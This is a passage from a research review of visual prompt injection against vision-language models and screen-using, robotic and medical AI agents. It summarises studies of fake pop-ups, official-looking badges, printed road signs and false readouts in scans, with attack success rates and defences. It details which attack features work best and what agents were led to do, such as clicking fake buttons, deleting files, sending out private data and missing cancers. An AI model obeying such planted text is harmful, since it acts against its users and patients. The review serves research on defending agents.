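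Liu, Xu and colleagues (2026) found in *Dressed in Authority* that removing the logos from official-looking pages reduced models' compliance with harmful requests but did not eliminate it.

### A badge on a shopping page

Authority cues can also change what an agent does. In *What Is Your AI Agent Buying?*, Allouah, Besbes and colleagues (2025) gave VLM agents a screenshot of eight products and asked them to buy a good one for a typical person. They randomly assigned badges to the products and also varied position, price and ratings. The table shows what happens to a product that an agent would otherwise choose 10% of the time:

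| Agent | With "Overall Pick" | With "Sponsored" |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 24.3% | 8.9% |
| GPT-4.1 | 19.9% | 8.0% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 42.6% | 7.9% |

For Claude, the shop's "Overall Pick" badge raised a product's chances of being chosen about as much as nearly halving its price. Neither that badge nor the "Sponsored" badge contains an instruction. The "Sponsored" badge also adds visible text to a product, but it lowers the product's chances, so greater visibility can't be the main reason "Overall Pick" helps. The effects persisted when the agents received the products as a typed list with no image, so they don't depend on how a badge looks.

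### Deference or reasonable use of evidence?

These results could mean that a model defers to a source because of its status, whatever the evidence, or that it treats the source as evidence, as people do when they trust a timetable over a stranger's guess. The two explanations usually predict the same behaviour. Their predictions differ mainly when the text concerns something outside the source's expertise, when the model has better evidence of its own, or when the user has told it to disregard the source.

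Some of the data are consistent with models sensibly using a source as evidence of reliability. Qwen's ranking of the eight news outlets closely followed the ratings of Media Bias/Fact Check, a website that grades news sources (a correlation of 0.88), although it placed the *Daily Mail* too high. *In Agents We Trust, but Who Do Agents Trust?* (Khan, Amani and colleagues, 2026) tested twelve language models on text alone, attaching different journals to research papers with equivalent content. The models favoured the *New England Journal of Medicine* in 96% of comparisons when the papers were about health and 19% when they were about computer vision. A model that responded only to prestige would have favoured the journal in both fields.

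Trusting an expert can also pay off on average. Mammen, Joswin and Venkitachalam (2026), in *Who Endorsed It?*, added a single typed line to exam questions stating that a person of a given rank thinks the answer is, say, B. They tested 11 language models and changed only the rank and whether the suggested answer was right. On one set of medical questions, a version of DeepSeek-R1 scored 54.3% without a suggestion. A wrong suggestion lowered its accuracy by 1.9 points when it came from a first-year student and by 35.6 points when it came from a board-certified physician. But a physician's correct suggestion raised accuracy by 38.1 points. If the physician is right with probability p, the expected change in points is

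38.1p − 35.6(1 − p)

This is positive whenever p is above about 0.48. A qualified doctor should easily exceed that on such questions, so the model would do better by following the doctor's answer. The experiment makes the habit look worse than it is because it deliberately attributes wrong answers to the doctor, though an attacker would do the same.

Joswin, Medicherla and Mammen (2026), in *A Mechanistic View of Authority Hierarchy in LLM Sycophancy*, found a ranking similar to GradeTrap's in three small language models. A physician's wrong suggestion lowered their accuracy to 15%, 29% and 34%, while suggestions from lower ranks lowered it less. These typed suggestions had much larger effects than GradeTrap's cards, which may have more to do with the instructions than with images, since GradeTrap told its models to ignore the cards. Rank doesn't always matter in text, either. *When Truth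 Is Overridden* (2025) reports that models agreed with users' wrong opinions regardless of the expertise the users claimed. This may be because the opinions came from the users themselves, whom a model might try to please whatever their rank.

Other findings are hard to defend as good judgement. In *Whose Facts Win?*, Schuster, Gautam and Markert (2026) gave 13 language models conflicting tables of facts about invented people and places. The models generally trusted a government agency more than a newspaper, and a newspaper more than a private person or a social media user. But when the social media user's table appeared twice, the models favoured the user over the government. Naming two users above a single copy of the table had no such effect. The models were responding to repeated text, which adds no evidence, and not to the number of sources.

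Khan and colleagues also found that models gave a news outlet different weight depending on whether its age appeared as a number of years or as a founding date. When models had to choose among real news articles, telling them not to favour any outlet did little to reduce their preference for particular outlets and sometimes strengthened it.

A model sometimes follows a weak source when it should rely on its own view of the picture. Rahimiakbar, Baghal Asl and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond What They Say*, asked Qwen2.5-VL-7B about the colours of shapes. They then credited a wrong answer to an earlier annotator and warned that it might be incorrect. Qwen gave that answer in 43 of 49 scenes that it had got right without the hint. In 38 of them its explanation mentioned the suggestion, so a model can report a cue and still follow it.

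Newer models did better when the picture was clear. When a wrong answer about a recoloured photograph was endorsed in both the image and the prompt, GPT-6 Luna followed it in none of 48 cases and Claude Haiku 5.5 in 2 of 49. On harder questions that compared images, GPT-6 Luna followed the wrong answer in 19 of 22 cases and Claude Haiku 5.5 in 19 of 21. This is consistent with models relying on other sources when their own evidence is weak. The harder questions had only two options, so some of the correct answers given without hints were probably lucky guesses.

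Models seem to have learned roughly which sources are reliable, but they apply this knowledge clumsily. GradeTrap's official answer key also counts against the charitable reading, because the user had said to ignore it, however reliable answer keys usually are. Even well-founded trust in a newspaper is easy to exploit in an image, because anyone can paste in its logo.

### Believing a claim and obeying a command

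Nearly all of these experiments measure belief, meaning whether a source's claim changes the model's answer to the user's question. Belief is different from obedience, since a model might accept that a notice comes from the IT department and still not send the department a password.

A model's readiness to believe an official-looking card is a poor guide to whether it will carry out an unauthorised command. Claude Haiku 4.5 switched to the official key's answer in about a third of its GradeTrap replies, but in Zhang and colleagues' tests it almost never carried out a command in a document image. GradeTrap differs from those tests in almost every respect, so the two rates can't be compared precisely.

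When the user has already asked for an action, an attacker can still succeed just by getting the model to believe the text in an image, as with the drone in *CHAI*. The shopping agents were already going to buy something, and a badge influenced what they chose. Training a model to refuse injected instructions may not help in such cases, because the image contains no instruction to refuse.

There is less evidence about how apparent authorship affects commands, and most of it comes from typed text. Ye and colleagues' work on role confusion suggests that a command succeeds more often when its style resembles the user's. Users are entitled to give an agent orders whether or not they are experts, whereas the authority of a good newspaper or a doctor only gives the agent reason to believe what they say. A logo that makes a claim more believable may therefore do little to make an agent follow a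 command, unless it suggests that the command comes from somebody the agent is supposed to obey.

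## Tests of fake system windows on agents that use screens

An agent that uses a screen works in a loop. Its software takes a screenshot and passes it to the model along with the user's task and a record of earlier steps. The model writes a short plan and picks an action, such as clicking 600 pixels from the left edge and 340 from the top. The software carries out the action and takes a new screenshot. The loop repeats until the model declares the task finished or reaches a limit on steps.

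The operating system records which program drew each window, but a screenshot records only colours. If a web page draws a grey box with a title bar and two buttons, the model gets much the same pixels as it would from a real system window. The model can't ignore all such windows, because programs use real ones to get permission to open files, install updates or save work. A fake system window may therefore have an authority that a newspaper's logo lacks, since an agent often has to respond to the computer's own messages before it can finish its task.

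Some agents also receive text about the screen. The software puts a numbered tag on each clickable element and gives the model a list of those elements with short descriptions. An attacker's words may then reach the agent twice, once in the image and once as text.

### A pop-up changed one part at a time

Zhang, Yu and Yang (2024) ran the most detailed ablations of a fake window, which are also among the oldest. In *Attacking Vision-Language Computer Agents via Pop-ups*, they added pop-ups to 50 easy desktop tasks and 72 easy web tasks. Each pop-up had an attention-getting line, an instruction to click a particular place, and an "OK" banner along the bottom. The attention-getting line summarised the user's request, which a real attacker would rarely know. Agents with tags also got a hidden description of the pop-up in their text list.

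Five models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic clicked the pop-up in 62% to 100% of the steps in which one appeared. One misled agent could add many clicks to the total in a single task, because clicking had no effect and a pop-up appeared on every screen that had room for it.

For the ablations, the researchers used GPT-4 Turbo on the desktop and GPT-4o on the web. Success rates are in per cent of steps:

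| Version of the pop-up | Desktop, screenshot only | Desktop, with tags | Web, with tags |
|---|---|---|---|
| Default | 93.3 | 91.8 | 62.1 |
| Attention line is a virus alert | 90.0 | 58.3 | 1.1 |
| Attention line guesses the user's task | 53.9 | 34.4 | 8.0 |
| Instruction gives no location | 11.3 | 72.8 | 58.4 |
| Instruction gives a random location | 11.8 | 13.7 | 4.1 |
| Banner says "advertisement" | 66.5 | 77.9 | about 56 |
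| Hidden description left empty | – | 68.1 | 42.9 |
| Half the size | 87.4 | 90.1 | 60.0 |
| No words at all | 2.4 | 3.7 | 0.0 |

A virus alert worked almost as well as the task summary on the agent that saw only screenshots, but it worked far less well on the agents with tags. Zhang, Yu and Yang suspect that safety training on text made models wary of the alert when it also appeared in their text list. That is plausible, but they didn't test it by removing the alert from the list while leaving it in the picture. The screenshot-only agent also clicked virus alerts much more often than pop-ups that guessed at its task, probably because a wrong guess looks like a button for another task, while a virus would concern any user.

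The agents' written plans fit this pattern. In 50 plans that led to a click on the pop-up, the screenshot-only agent mentioned the task summary in 2% and the "OK" button in 52%. For the desktop agent with tags, the figures were 62% and 6%. The plans don't fully record what influenced the agent, though, because it sometimes wrote a sensible plan and clicked the pop-up anyway.

The attack depended heavily on the pop-up giving its correct location. When the pop-up asked for a click without saying where, the attack's success rate against the screenshot-only agent dropped from 93.3% to 11.3%. The researchers think that the agent couldn't work out the pop-up's position. But an agent that kept trying and missing should have run out of steps, and this one still completed 7 of its 50 tasks, against 9 with no pop-ups. It may mostly have ignored the request. When the pop-up gave a random location, the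 attack's success rate was just as low, but the agent completed only one task, which suggests that it was clicking wherever the text told it to. The task counts are small, but they fit an agent that tends to copy coordinates, since it has to produce coordinates next.

A side test removed the request to click and left only the coordinates. The researchers had added a warning to every step, and the agent still clicked a pop-up at least once in 32% of tasks with the request and 44% without it. The difference is only six tasks, and the warning was aimed at instructions, so it may have been less effective against a bare location. Still, the attack evidently didn't need a commanding verb.

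Changing the banner from "OK" to "advertisement" left attack success above 55% in all three settings. An official appearance therefore wasn't necessary either, and the pop-ups were designed to look suspicious to people. The result is weak evidence on whether an official appearance would help. The change also removed the "OK" button, so the 27-point drop for the screenshot-only agent may have come from the missing button rather than the advertising notice.

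Leaving the hidden description empty reduced the attack's success rate by 24 points on the desktop and 19 on the web, so the text list helped, but most of the attack's success could come from the picture alone. Halving the pop-up's size made little difference. The agents almost never clicked a pop-up with no words in it.

### Size, highlighting and relevance

In the 2024 study, the pop-up's wording mattered more than its size. In *LaSM*, a paper on a defence, Yan, Gui and colleagues (2025) used 2,400 screenshots to test every combination of three pop-up sizes, text related or unrelated to the user's task, and highlighting or none. They counted a response as safe only if the model clicked the cross that closed the window.

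Without a defence, Qwen2-VL-7B closed 18.9% of the windows with unrelated text and 14.8% of those with related text. LLaVA-1.6-13B closed 68.6% and 60.8%. With unrelated text and no highlighting, Qwen's rate fell from 20.6% for the smallest windows to 13.1% for the largest, while LLaVA's rose from 64.3% to 70.9%. Highlighting raised some rates and lowered others, by at most 8 percentage points.

Related text was more harmful on average in both models, but the effect was far smaller than in the 2024 ablations. This may be partly because the measure counted a model as failing if it ignored the window and carried on with its task. These figures therefore don't show how often the text misled the models.

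### Pop-ups, messages and emails

*VPI-Bench* (Cao, Lim and colleagues, 2025) tested whether agents go beyond clicking a pop-up and do damage, such as deleting files or sending private data to a stranger. Its 306 test cases used imitations of five services. The attack text appeared in pop-up advertisements on Amazon, Booking.com and the BBC, in chat messages on Messenger, and in emails. Three language models judged each run by majority vote, and their verdicts matched human judgements of success in 95% of the cases checked.

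The table gives the share of cases in which the agent completed the attacker's task, in per cent:

| Agent | Amazon | Booking | BBC | Messenger | Email |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| *Full computer access* | | | | | |
| Claude Sonnet 3.7 | 31.7 | 36.7 | 16.7 | 46.2 | 37.2 |
| Claude Sonnet 3.5 | 4.4 | 12.2 | 0.0 | 51.3 | 44.9 |
| *Browser only* | | | | | |
| GPT-5 | 96.5 | 84.2 | 96.5 | 76.7 | 50.0 |
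| GPT-4o | 87.7 | 84.2 | 49.1 | 60.0 | 40.0 |
| Claude Sonnet 3.7 | 100.0 | 98.3 | 96.5 | 16.7 | 36.7 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 96.5 | 84.2 | 84.2 | 73.3 | 46.7 |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 73.7 | 86.0 | 87.7 | 53.3 | 30.0 |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 79.0 | 75.4 | 82.5 | 70.0 | 41.7 |

As a browser agent, Claude Sonnet 3.7 completed the attacker's task on Amazon every time, but with full computer access it did so in fewer than a third of cases. Both agents used the same model, so the model alone can't be the cause of the difference. Anthropic's computer-use software has extra protection against injections, and the two kinds of agent faced different test cases. The browser agents could also read the attack in the page's code, so their rates don't measure the effect of the image alone.

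With full computer access, Claude Sonnet 3.5 resisted most pop-ups but obeyed about half of the chat messages and emails, whereas the browser agents were more vulnerable to pop-ups. So pop-ups aren't always more dangerous than messages or emails, although the site, the user's task and the location of the attack all changed together.

In one comparison using the same email service, Gemini 2.5 Pro attempted the attacker's task in 96.67% of cases when the user asked for replies to emails and in 16.67% when the user asked for a summary. Cao and colleagues conclude that an attack works better when it resembles the user's task. Alternatively, asking the agent to reply may give it some permission to act on requests in the emails, much as explicit permission made Gemini carry out commands on every page in the Beihang experiments. Cao and colleagues did not vary the look of the attack text separately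 from its wording.

### Text in an app's own style

An attack can also look like an ordinary part of an app instead of a system message. In *MIRAGE*, Guo, Liu and colleagues (2026) edited screenshots of ten mobile apps so that reviews, comments and messages contained attack text in the app's own typeface. They made 1,111 cases from 96 original screenshots. In each case, the agent saw one screenshot and a harmless user request. The attack succeeded if the agent chose the attacker's action, such as tapping a particular comment.

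The attacks' success rate ranged from 23.0% for Qwen3-VL-32B to 30.2% for GPT-4o mini, with three other models in between. The researchers' software rejected any text that read like an explicit command, so the attacks relied on hints and plausible suggestions. The study didn't measure how often the agents chose the same actions on clean screenshots, so some successes may have been ordinary errors.

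An attack's success depended more on the action the attacker wanted than on the model. Texts meant to make agents wait, swipe or open an outside link succeeded up to 88% of the time. Getting an agent to go back, press and hold, or type something was much harder.

To test whether fitting an attack's text to its surroundings helps, Guo and colleagues replaced the fitted text with one fixed template for each type of action. The attack's success rate fell from 33% to 21% for GPT-4o mini and from 24% to 10% for Qwen3-VL-32B. They say the templates read like system banners, which the agents treated as out of place. If so, wording an attack like a system message can make it less effective inside a product review. But the templates also weren't adapted to the user's task or the rest of the screen, and that alone might explain the drop.

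A realistic look didn't predict success. In 200 cases, a language model's realism scores had practically no correlation (−0.03) with the share of agents each attack fooled. This evidence is limited because the software had already removed the least convincing images, which left little variation in realism, and because the scores agreed only loosely with human raters' scores. An older set of attacks that people found less realistic still succeeded 5 to 21 percentage points more often on three apps common to both sets, though its wording and targets also differed.

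### System windows with urgent wording

Wang, Cui and colleagues (2026) created the closest imitations of real system messages for *MMA-SafetyBench*, a benchmark from Alibaba and Zhejiang Gongshang University. They inserted fake warnings, permission requests and official notices into 1,083 recorded tasks: 200 on the web, 209 on desktops, 283 on phones, 200 with documents and 191 with videos. The fakes copied the style of the surrounding system, and their text described some response as urgent or mandatory.

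On web pages, desktops and phones, an attack succeeded if the model chose a click inside the fake button. Nobody carried out the click, so the benchmark measures decisions and not damage. A second, broader measure added cases in which the model accepted the attacker's request but missed the button, or abandoned the user's task. The table shows desktop results in per cent, with the last two columns giving the narrower measure under different system prompts:

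| Model | Clicked the fake button | Clicked, or task derailed | Clicked, neutral prompt | Clicked, safety prompt |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 75.1 | 93.8 | 67.0 | 29.2 |
| Claude 4.5 Sonnet | 42.6 | 79.0 | 37.3 | 17.2 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 73.7 | 94.7 | 65.1 | 20.1 |
| Qwen3-VL-32B | 80.4 | 95.7 | 72.3 | 45.0 |
| GLM-4.6V | 84.7 | 98.1 | 76.1 | 46.9 |
| Llama-3.2-11B-Vision | 14.4 | 40.7 | 35.9 | 8.6 |

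The broader measure counts failures that the narrower one misses. In one case, a model wrote that it would click the button authorising access, then aimed slightly outside it. But the broader measure may also count failures that the attack didn't cause, since GPT-5 failed about 21% of the desktop tasks without an attack. The 209 desktop cases come from only 42 tasks.

The original system prompts encouraged the behaviour that the benchmark counts as a failure. The desktop prompt told agents to trust messages on the screen, and the phone prompt told them to deal with urgent system messages immediately. The neutral prompt removed this advice and told agents not to give pop-ups priority over the user's task. With it, the pop-ups' average success rate across all models and kinds of task fell only from 55.2% to 50.6%, so the advice can't have caused most of the failures.

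Adding a line to the original prompts about refusing malicious or illegal requests had a much larger effect, reducing the average to 19.5%. The agents could evidently recognise many of the attacks once they had a reason to look for them. But Wang and colleagues don't report how many ordinary tasks the agents still completed with this line, so the reduction may partly reflect agents refusing harmless requests too.

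Every fake in the benchmark combined a system-like look with forceful wording. None showed the same warning in a plain box or a calm request in a system window, so the high rates can't be attributed to either feature alone. The earlier experiments with warning prefixes give some reason to think the wording matters, but they used an image-editing agent and no fake windows.

### Is the window just in the way?

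An agent might click a fake window only because it can't continue until the window is gone, as people do with cookie notices. If so, any obstacle with a button would work as well, whether or not it looked official.

The 2024 results count against the simplest version of this idea, because the researchers placed their pop-ups in empty parts of the screen, where they covered nothing. A model may still have learned that an open dialog disables everything behind it, and so treat even a dialog that covers nothing as an obstacle. But that wouldn't explain why the pop-up's text could apparently make an agent click random places elsewhere on the screen.

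Sun, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *AgentHijack*, added nine kinds of everyday disturbance, including pop-ups, to the 369 tasks of OSWorld, a standard desktop test, which gave 3,321 cases. They measured how many tasks the agents completed, not how often the agents clicked something harmful. Pop-ups did more harm than overlapping application windows to UI-TARS-1.5-7B, a model specialised in operating screens. It completed 24.2% of tasks normally, 22.8% with subtitles on the screen, 19.3% with overlapping windows, and 10.3% with pop-ups. Overlapping windows did more harm to Gemini 2.5 Pro, which completed 8.1% of tasks normally, 5.2% with pop-ups, and 2.8% with overlapping windows.

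Sun and colleagues also saw agents click pop-ups when the button they needed was fully visible. The pop-ups are meant to represent innocent interruptions, but the published example contains an instruction to click at given coordinates, as the 2024 pop-ups did. Some of the damage may therefore come from agents obeying the text. The researchers varied the pop-ups' content but didn't compare official and plain styling using the same words.

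A better test gives the agent a safe way to remove the obstacle. *The Blind Spot of Agent Safety* (Ding, Zhai and colleagues, 2026) presents *OS-Blind*, a benchmark in which a pop-up blocks the screen in 50 of the 300 tasks. One button accepts a misleading request and another rejects it. Either button closes the pop-up, so the agent can continue its task without accepting. Claude 4.5 Sonnet still accepted in 94% of these tasks and Claude 4.5 Opus in 44%, while several open models accepted in all of them.

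These figures need adjusting, because Ding and colleagues ran each task three times and counted a success if the agent accepted even once. If p is the chance of accepting in a single run, and the runs are independent, then

P(at least one acceptance) = 1 − (1 − p)³

An agent that chose between the two buttons at random would score 87.5%. With 50 tasks, Sonnet's 94% is hardly distinguishable from that, so it may have been dismissing the window without favoring either button. Opus's 44% corresponds to about 18% per run if every task is equally difficult, so it usually rejected the request. The open models that scored 100% must have favored the accepting button, perhaps because of the text or because accepting is the usual way to continue in real software.

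Attacks can work without blocking anything, as the emails in *VPI-Bench* and the reviews in *MIRAGE* did. But blocking may still explain much of the success of fake system windows. Researchers could test this by showing the same window, with working accept and close buttons, either covering the button the agent needs or leaving it clear. Repeating each version in a system-style frame and a plain one, with the same wording, would also measure the effect of the official look.

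### Rates that developers report

Most of the models in these experiments are no longer the newest, and developers' own tests suggest that vulnerability has changed quickly. According to VentureBeat, the system card for Claude Opus 4.6, published in February 2026, reports that a single attack on a graphical interface succeeded 17.8% of the time without extra safeguards. Within 200 attempts, attackers succeeded in 78.6% of cases without the safeguards and 57.1% with them. Those percentages would fit a test with only 14 scenarios, where attackers succeeded in 11 without the safeguards and 8 with them. If every scenario had been equally vulnerable, attackers would almost certainly have succeeded in all of them within 200 attempts, so a few must have been much harder to attack than the rest.

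In a coding environment, none of 200 attempts worked on the same model. This doesn't contradict the lower success of commands in document images, because coding and using a screen are different tasks. An agent that uses a screen also has to act on what it sees, unlike one that summarises a document.

Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5 followed in July. The Decoder reports that no attack succeeded in its 129 browser scenarios. The true success rate for similar attacks could still be as high as about 2.3%. In a more general test by the security firm Gray Swan, attackers succeeded within 15 attempts 2.0% of the time, down from 5.5% for Opus 4.8.

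Results on one developer's system don't carry over to other agents. In *Benchmarking Web Agent Defenses Against Adaptive Visual Prompt Injection* (2026), pages adapted to each defence compromised web agents about 92% of the time on average. The developers' figures also combine many kinds of attack, so they don't show whether newer models have become better at resisting official-looking windows in particular or injected instructions in general.

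## Tests in physical scenes, clinics and products in use

Field tests add conditions that distort what the model sees, which screenshots and rendered pages lack, such as a robot's shaking camera, changing light, or a sign five metres away and turned from the lens. Some also add a real workflow, such as describing a scan or building a website. But most field tests use one finished attack, so they rarely show which feature of it made the model obey.

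### A printed instruction in front of a vehicle

Ling and colleagues used an unmanned ground vehicle that sent its camera images to a server, where a VLM chose each move from a short list that included turning, moving forward and stopping. The attack, an instruction printed on an object in view, succeeded in 80% of trials on Llama 3.2 Vision and in 92% to 98% on five other models, all of them now old.

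These rates may overstate how well the attacks worked. The researchers counted a success whenever the attacker's target word appeared in the output, without subtracting how often it would have appeared anyway. If the target was an ordinary move such as stopping, some of the successes may have been normal driving.

The team also varied the viewing conditions and asked ten volunteers to rate how readable the text was, from 1 to 5. The table gives the lowest and highest success rates among the six models:

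| Condition | Success rate (%) | Human rating |
|---|---|---|
| 1 metre away | 81–99 | 5 |
| 4 metres away | 36–71 | 3 |
| 5 metres away | 5–36 | 2 |
| Seen from 45° | 53–82 | 4 |
| Seen from 60° | 3–31 | 3 |
| At night | 55–97 | 3 |
| Blurred by driving on grass | 25–55 | 2 |

People rated the text equally legible at night, at 4 metres and from 60°, yet the attack's success rates in these conditions differ enormously. Human legibility is therefore a rough guide at best, as with the images containing two overlapping phrases. Ling and colleagues call the attack highly robust to viewing angle, but this is true only up to about 45°. Distance may matter less in practice than the table suggests, because a sign appears larger as a vehicle drives towards it.

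Obedience also varied with the object carrying the text. Claude 3.5 Sonnet obeyed in 98% of trials when the text was on a paper bag or a screen, 60% when it was on a book and 43% when it was on a poster. The volunteers found the text perfectly readable on all four. A poster probably looks more official than a paper bag, so these results are no evidence that an official look makes the model more likely to obey. The letters may also have differed in size.

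The language of the sign mattered more than the examples in *CHAI* suggested. GPT-4o obeyed English instructions in 95% of trials and Chinese, French and Spanish ones in 87% or 88%. GPT-4 Turbo obeyed English instructions in 98% of trials, but those in each of the other languages in 24% or less. French and Spanish use nearly the same letters as English, so trouble reading the characters can't easily explain GPT-4 Turbo's lower rates.

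All these signs addressed the model by the name the researchers had given it. They chose this wording after a small trial in which four chatbots had to count the stoplights in a picture that also contained a competing order. When the order didn't name a model, ChatGPT and Claude obeyed it and Gemini and Doubao didn't. All four obeyed when the order applied only to a model with the chatbot's assigned name, and none did when it applied only to a model with another name.

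The failure of the wrong name shows little, because a model has no reason to follow an order addressed to someone else. The change in Gemini and Doubao is more interesting because it may mean that a name makes an order seem to come from someone entitled to give it. But the trial was tiny, and the named version also had a different sentence structure.

### Signs that a robot should obey

A document assistant is usually safest ignoring commands in a document, but a robot can't ignore every sign it sees. Chang and colleagues give the example of a sign telling a car to turn right. The sign could lead the car around a roadblock, direct drivers to a car park that this passenger doesn't want, or send the car over a cliff.

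They therefore classify signs by what happens if the agent follows them. A sign is helpful if following it leads to a safe plan, even one that overrides the user, and misleading if following it leads to a plan that is unsafe or departs from the user's request for no good reason. By this definition, an agent has to consider the situation to tell the two kinds apart, because the wording and lettering alone aren't enough.

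The main tests used 250 image-editing cases and 100 household robot cases, with white text digitally overlaid on a corner of each picture. In the editing cases, the helpful text consisted of copyright notices and requests not to alter the picture. In the robot cases, helpful text might be a notice that a microwave was out of use, while misleading text could be an instruction to throw away what the robot was holding.

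Most of the seven models detected the text in more than 80% of pictures when asked to look for it, but often ignored it when planning. GPT-5 acted on only 3.7% of the helpful cues and none of the misleading ones, so it is hard to hijack but also likely to miss a warning.

The researchers' defence splits the work into three calls to the model. An observer lists all the text and symbols in the picture. A judge compares the list with the user's request and with safety rules for the setting, then labels the cue helpful or misleading. A planner follows the sign in the first case and the user in the second. Each cell gives the percentage of misleading cues followed, then of helpful cues followed:

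| Model | No defence | Observer only | Judge only | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 8.0 / 65.0 | 2.4 / 70.7 | 1.8 / 97.0 | 0.7 / 99.0 |
| GPT-5 | 0.0 / 3.7 | 3.5 / 21.3 | 2.9 / 66.0 | 0.0 / 97.0 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 5.5 / 45.3 | 36.0 / 52.0 | 0.4 / 0.1 | 0.7 / 100.0 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 11.5 / 9.3 | 29.1 / 28.3 | 0.0 / 0.0 | 3.3 / 98.0 |
| Qwen2.5-VL-7B | 1.5 / 2.0 | 5.8 / 1.7 | 3.1 / 70.7 | 0.7 / 90.0 |
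| InternVL3-8B | 3.0 / 5.0 | 6.0 / 0.1 | 6.0 / 4.0 | 2.3 / 91.0 |
| DeepSeek-VL-7B | 0.0 / 3.0 | 4.0 / 1.7 | 2.0 / 1.7 | 0.0 / 38.0 |

With both parts in place, six of the seven models followed at least 90% of the helpful cues and almost none of the misleading ones. DeepSeek still did poorly on helpful cues.

The "observer only" column is the most relevant to why models obey. Chang and colleagues write that the observer alone moderately reduces misleading behaviour, but their table shows a reduction only for GPT-4o. The other six models followed more misleading cues with the observer than without it, and Gemini's rate rose from 5.5% to 36.0%. The observer left the picture unchanged but gave the model the words as typed text too. The increase fits the Beihang experiment in which Qwen obeyed a faulty transcript of a page far more often than the page itself. It also suggests that much of the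 undefended models' resistance came from the words being in an image, or from inattention, rather than from judging the sign untrustworthy.

The paper also states that most models were more susceptible to misleading cues than to helpful ones. The table's rates without a defense, which seem to come from the image-editing test, show the opposite for every model except Claude. The claim may be more accurate for the robot scenes.

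### The cost of ignoring all text

Chang and colleagues compared their defence with a filter that treats any instruction or warning in a picture as an attack and removes it. With the filter, the GPT-4o agent followed none of the misleading cues but also none of the helpful ones, whatever introduction preceded the command. Ling and colleagues found the same trade-off with their printed signs. Masking all the text in the camera image protected the models best but also hid the signs a robot needs to find its way. Masking only suspicious keywords let more attacks through.

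Nearly every sign on an ordinary street is genuine, so a robot that ignores all of them misses many true warnings for each attack it blocks. In one demonstration by Chang and colleagues, a user asked a robot arm to put a toy in a box, and the undefended GPT-4o agent moved the toy despite a handwritten note warning that the paint was still wet. The agent also refused a harmless request when a nearby picture contained an irrelevant order to stop. The defended version handled both cases correctly.

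The same pattern appeared in street scenes, where the undefended model turned because of a billboard and drove past a "Road Closed" sign. These are single cases, and the street scenes were edited photographs, so they illustrate the two errors but don't measure how common they are.

If the judge accepts a prohibition as genuine, the planner drops the user's request, so anyone who can write a convincing prohibition could stop the agent from working. The defence's success rates don't capture this weakness. An agent that obeys 99% of notices against editing will presumably obey a forged one. Chang and colleagues suspect that signs with an authoritative tone could get past such a judge, but leave the test to future work. They also wrote separate instructions for each setting, which may have tailored the judge to the kinds of notice in the test. The defence's three calls take longer than one, which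 matters in a moving car.

### Scans and surgical video

Hospitals often receive scans from outside clinics, which gives a planted instruction a plausible way in. Clusmann, Ferber and colleagues (2025), in *Prompt injection attacks on vision language models in oncology*, tested this with 18 images of confirmed cancers. There were three each of liver CT, MRI and ultrasound scans, photographs of melanomas, endoscopic pictures and stained tissue samples. The user asked for a description, and the attack told the model to report that the organ was healthy. The researchers typed the attack into the prompt, wrote it in the image, or wrote it in another image sent just before. A physician then checked whether each reply missed the cancer:

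| Model | Missed without attack (%) | Missed with attack (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Claude 3 Opus | 35 | 70 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 17 | 57 |
| GPT-4o | 22 | 89 |
| Reka Core | 41 | 92 |

The right-hand column pools typed and image attacks, so it doesn't measure the effect of words in images alone. The image attacks used type sizes 14 and 6 in pictures 4,457 pixels wide. On GPT-4o and Reka Core, the small letters did about as much harm as the large ones, and so did dark grey letters on a near-black background. On the Claude models, the grey letters had much less effect. With grey text, Claude 3 Opus missed 14% of the cancers, fewer than with no attack, so it probably didn't read the words.

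The models were unreliable to begin with, identifying the organ correctly only 59% to 80% of the time. Models may rely more on any text that offers an answer when they are uncertain about the image, as newer models did on the harder questions about comparing images. A reminder to act ethically cut the attack's success on Claude 3.5 Sonnet from 64.8% to 27.8%, but it didn't significantly help the other three models, and neither did having a second copy of the model check their answers.

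The attack in that study both gave an order and supplied a false finding. A follow-up on surgical video dropped the order. Zhang, Qadir and colleagues (2026), in *Prompt injection attacks on vision-language models for surgical decision support*, showed four models 100 short clips and asked, for example, whether there was bleeding or whether a needle remained in the patient. A small box in the corner imitated the readout of an automatic detection system and gave a false result. The table shows the share of correct answers in per cent:

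| Model | No box | First frame only | First half | Whole clip |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 80 | 71 | 54 | 50 |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 74 | 61 | 29 | 22 |
| o4-mini-high | 65 | 44 | 30 | 24 |
| Qwen2.5-VL-32B | 70 | 39 | 26 | 16 |

A false readout can evidently mislead these models without any command. Showing one in just a single frame, out of roughly 750 in a typical clip, lowered accuracy by 21 points for o4-mini-high and 31 points for Qwen.

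It is less clear whether the official look mattered. On ten clips with visible bleeding, the researchers compared the usual box with the same kind of false claim placed among equipment readings, such as gas flow. The equipment style never misled the models more than the usual box did. Gemini 1.5 Pro was right 57% of the time with the usual box and 90% with the equipment style, while o4-mini-high was right 50% of the time with both. But the usual box already resembled a system message, and the claim may have been harder to notice among other readings. The study didn't include the proper comparison, a plain caption with the same words, size and position.

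In another test, the models had to describe the colour, flow, source and amount of blood before giving a verdict. These descriptions also became less accurate when the false readout was on the screen. Zhang, Qadir and colleagues conclude that the text disrupts the model's perception rather than only overriding its final answer. That is possible, but a model that had already accepted the readout might also write a description to match it.

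Ignoring all text would be costly in an operating theatre as well, since the screen may show genuine equipment readings.

### Demonstrations on products

Attacks on commercial chatbots appeared as soon as they accepted pictures. *Multi-modal prompt injection image attacks against GPT-4V* (Willison, 2023) describes an example from October 2023. Riley Goodside, an early user of GPT-4V, wrote instructions in off-white letters on a white square, so that the image looked blank. When he uploaded it and asked what it said, the model replied, as instructed, that it didn't know and then mentioned a 10% sale at the cosmetics chain Sephora.

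The square contained nothing else that could have suggested a sale, so the text must have caused the reply. The example also showed that a model can act on words that the user can't see, so a quick look at the picture won't reliably catch them. Willison describes a more harmful example from the same weeks, in which Johann Rehberger used text in a cartoon to make GPT-4V send a summary of a private conversation to an outside server.

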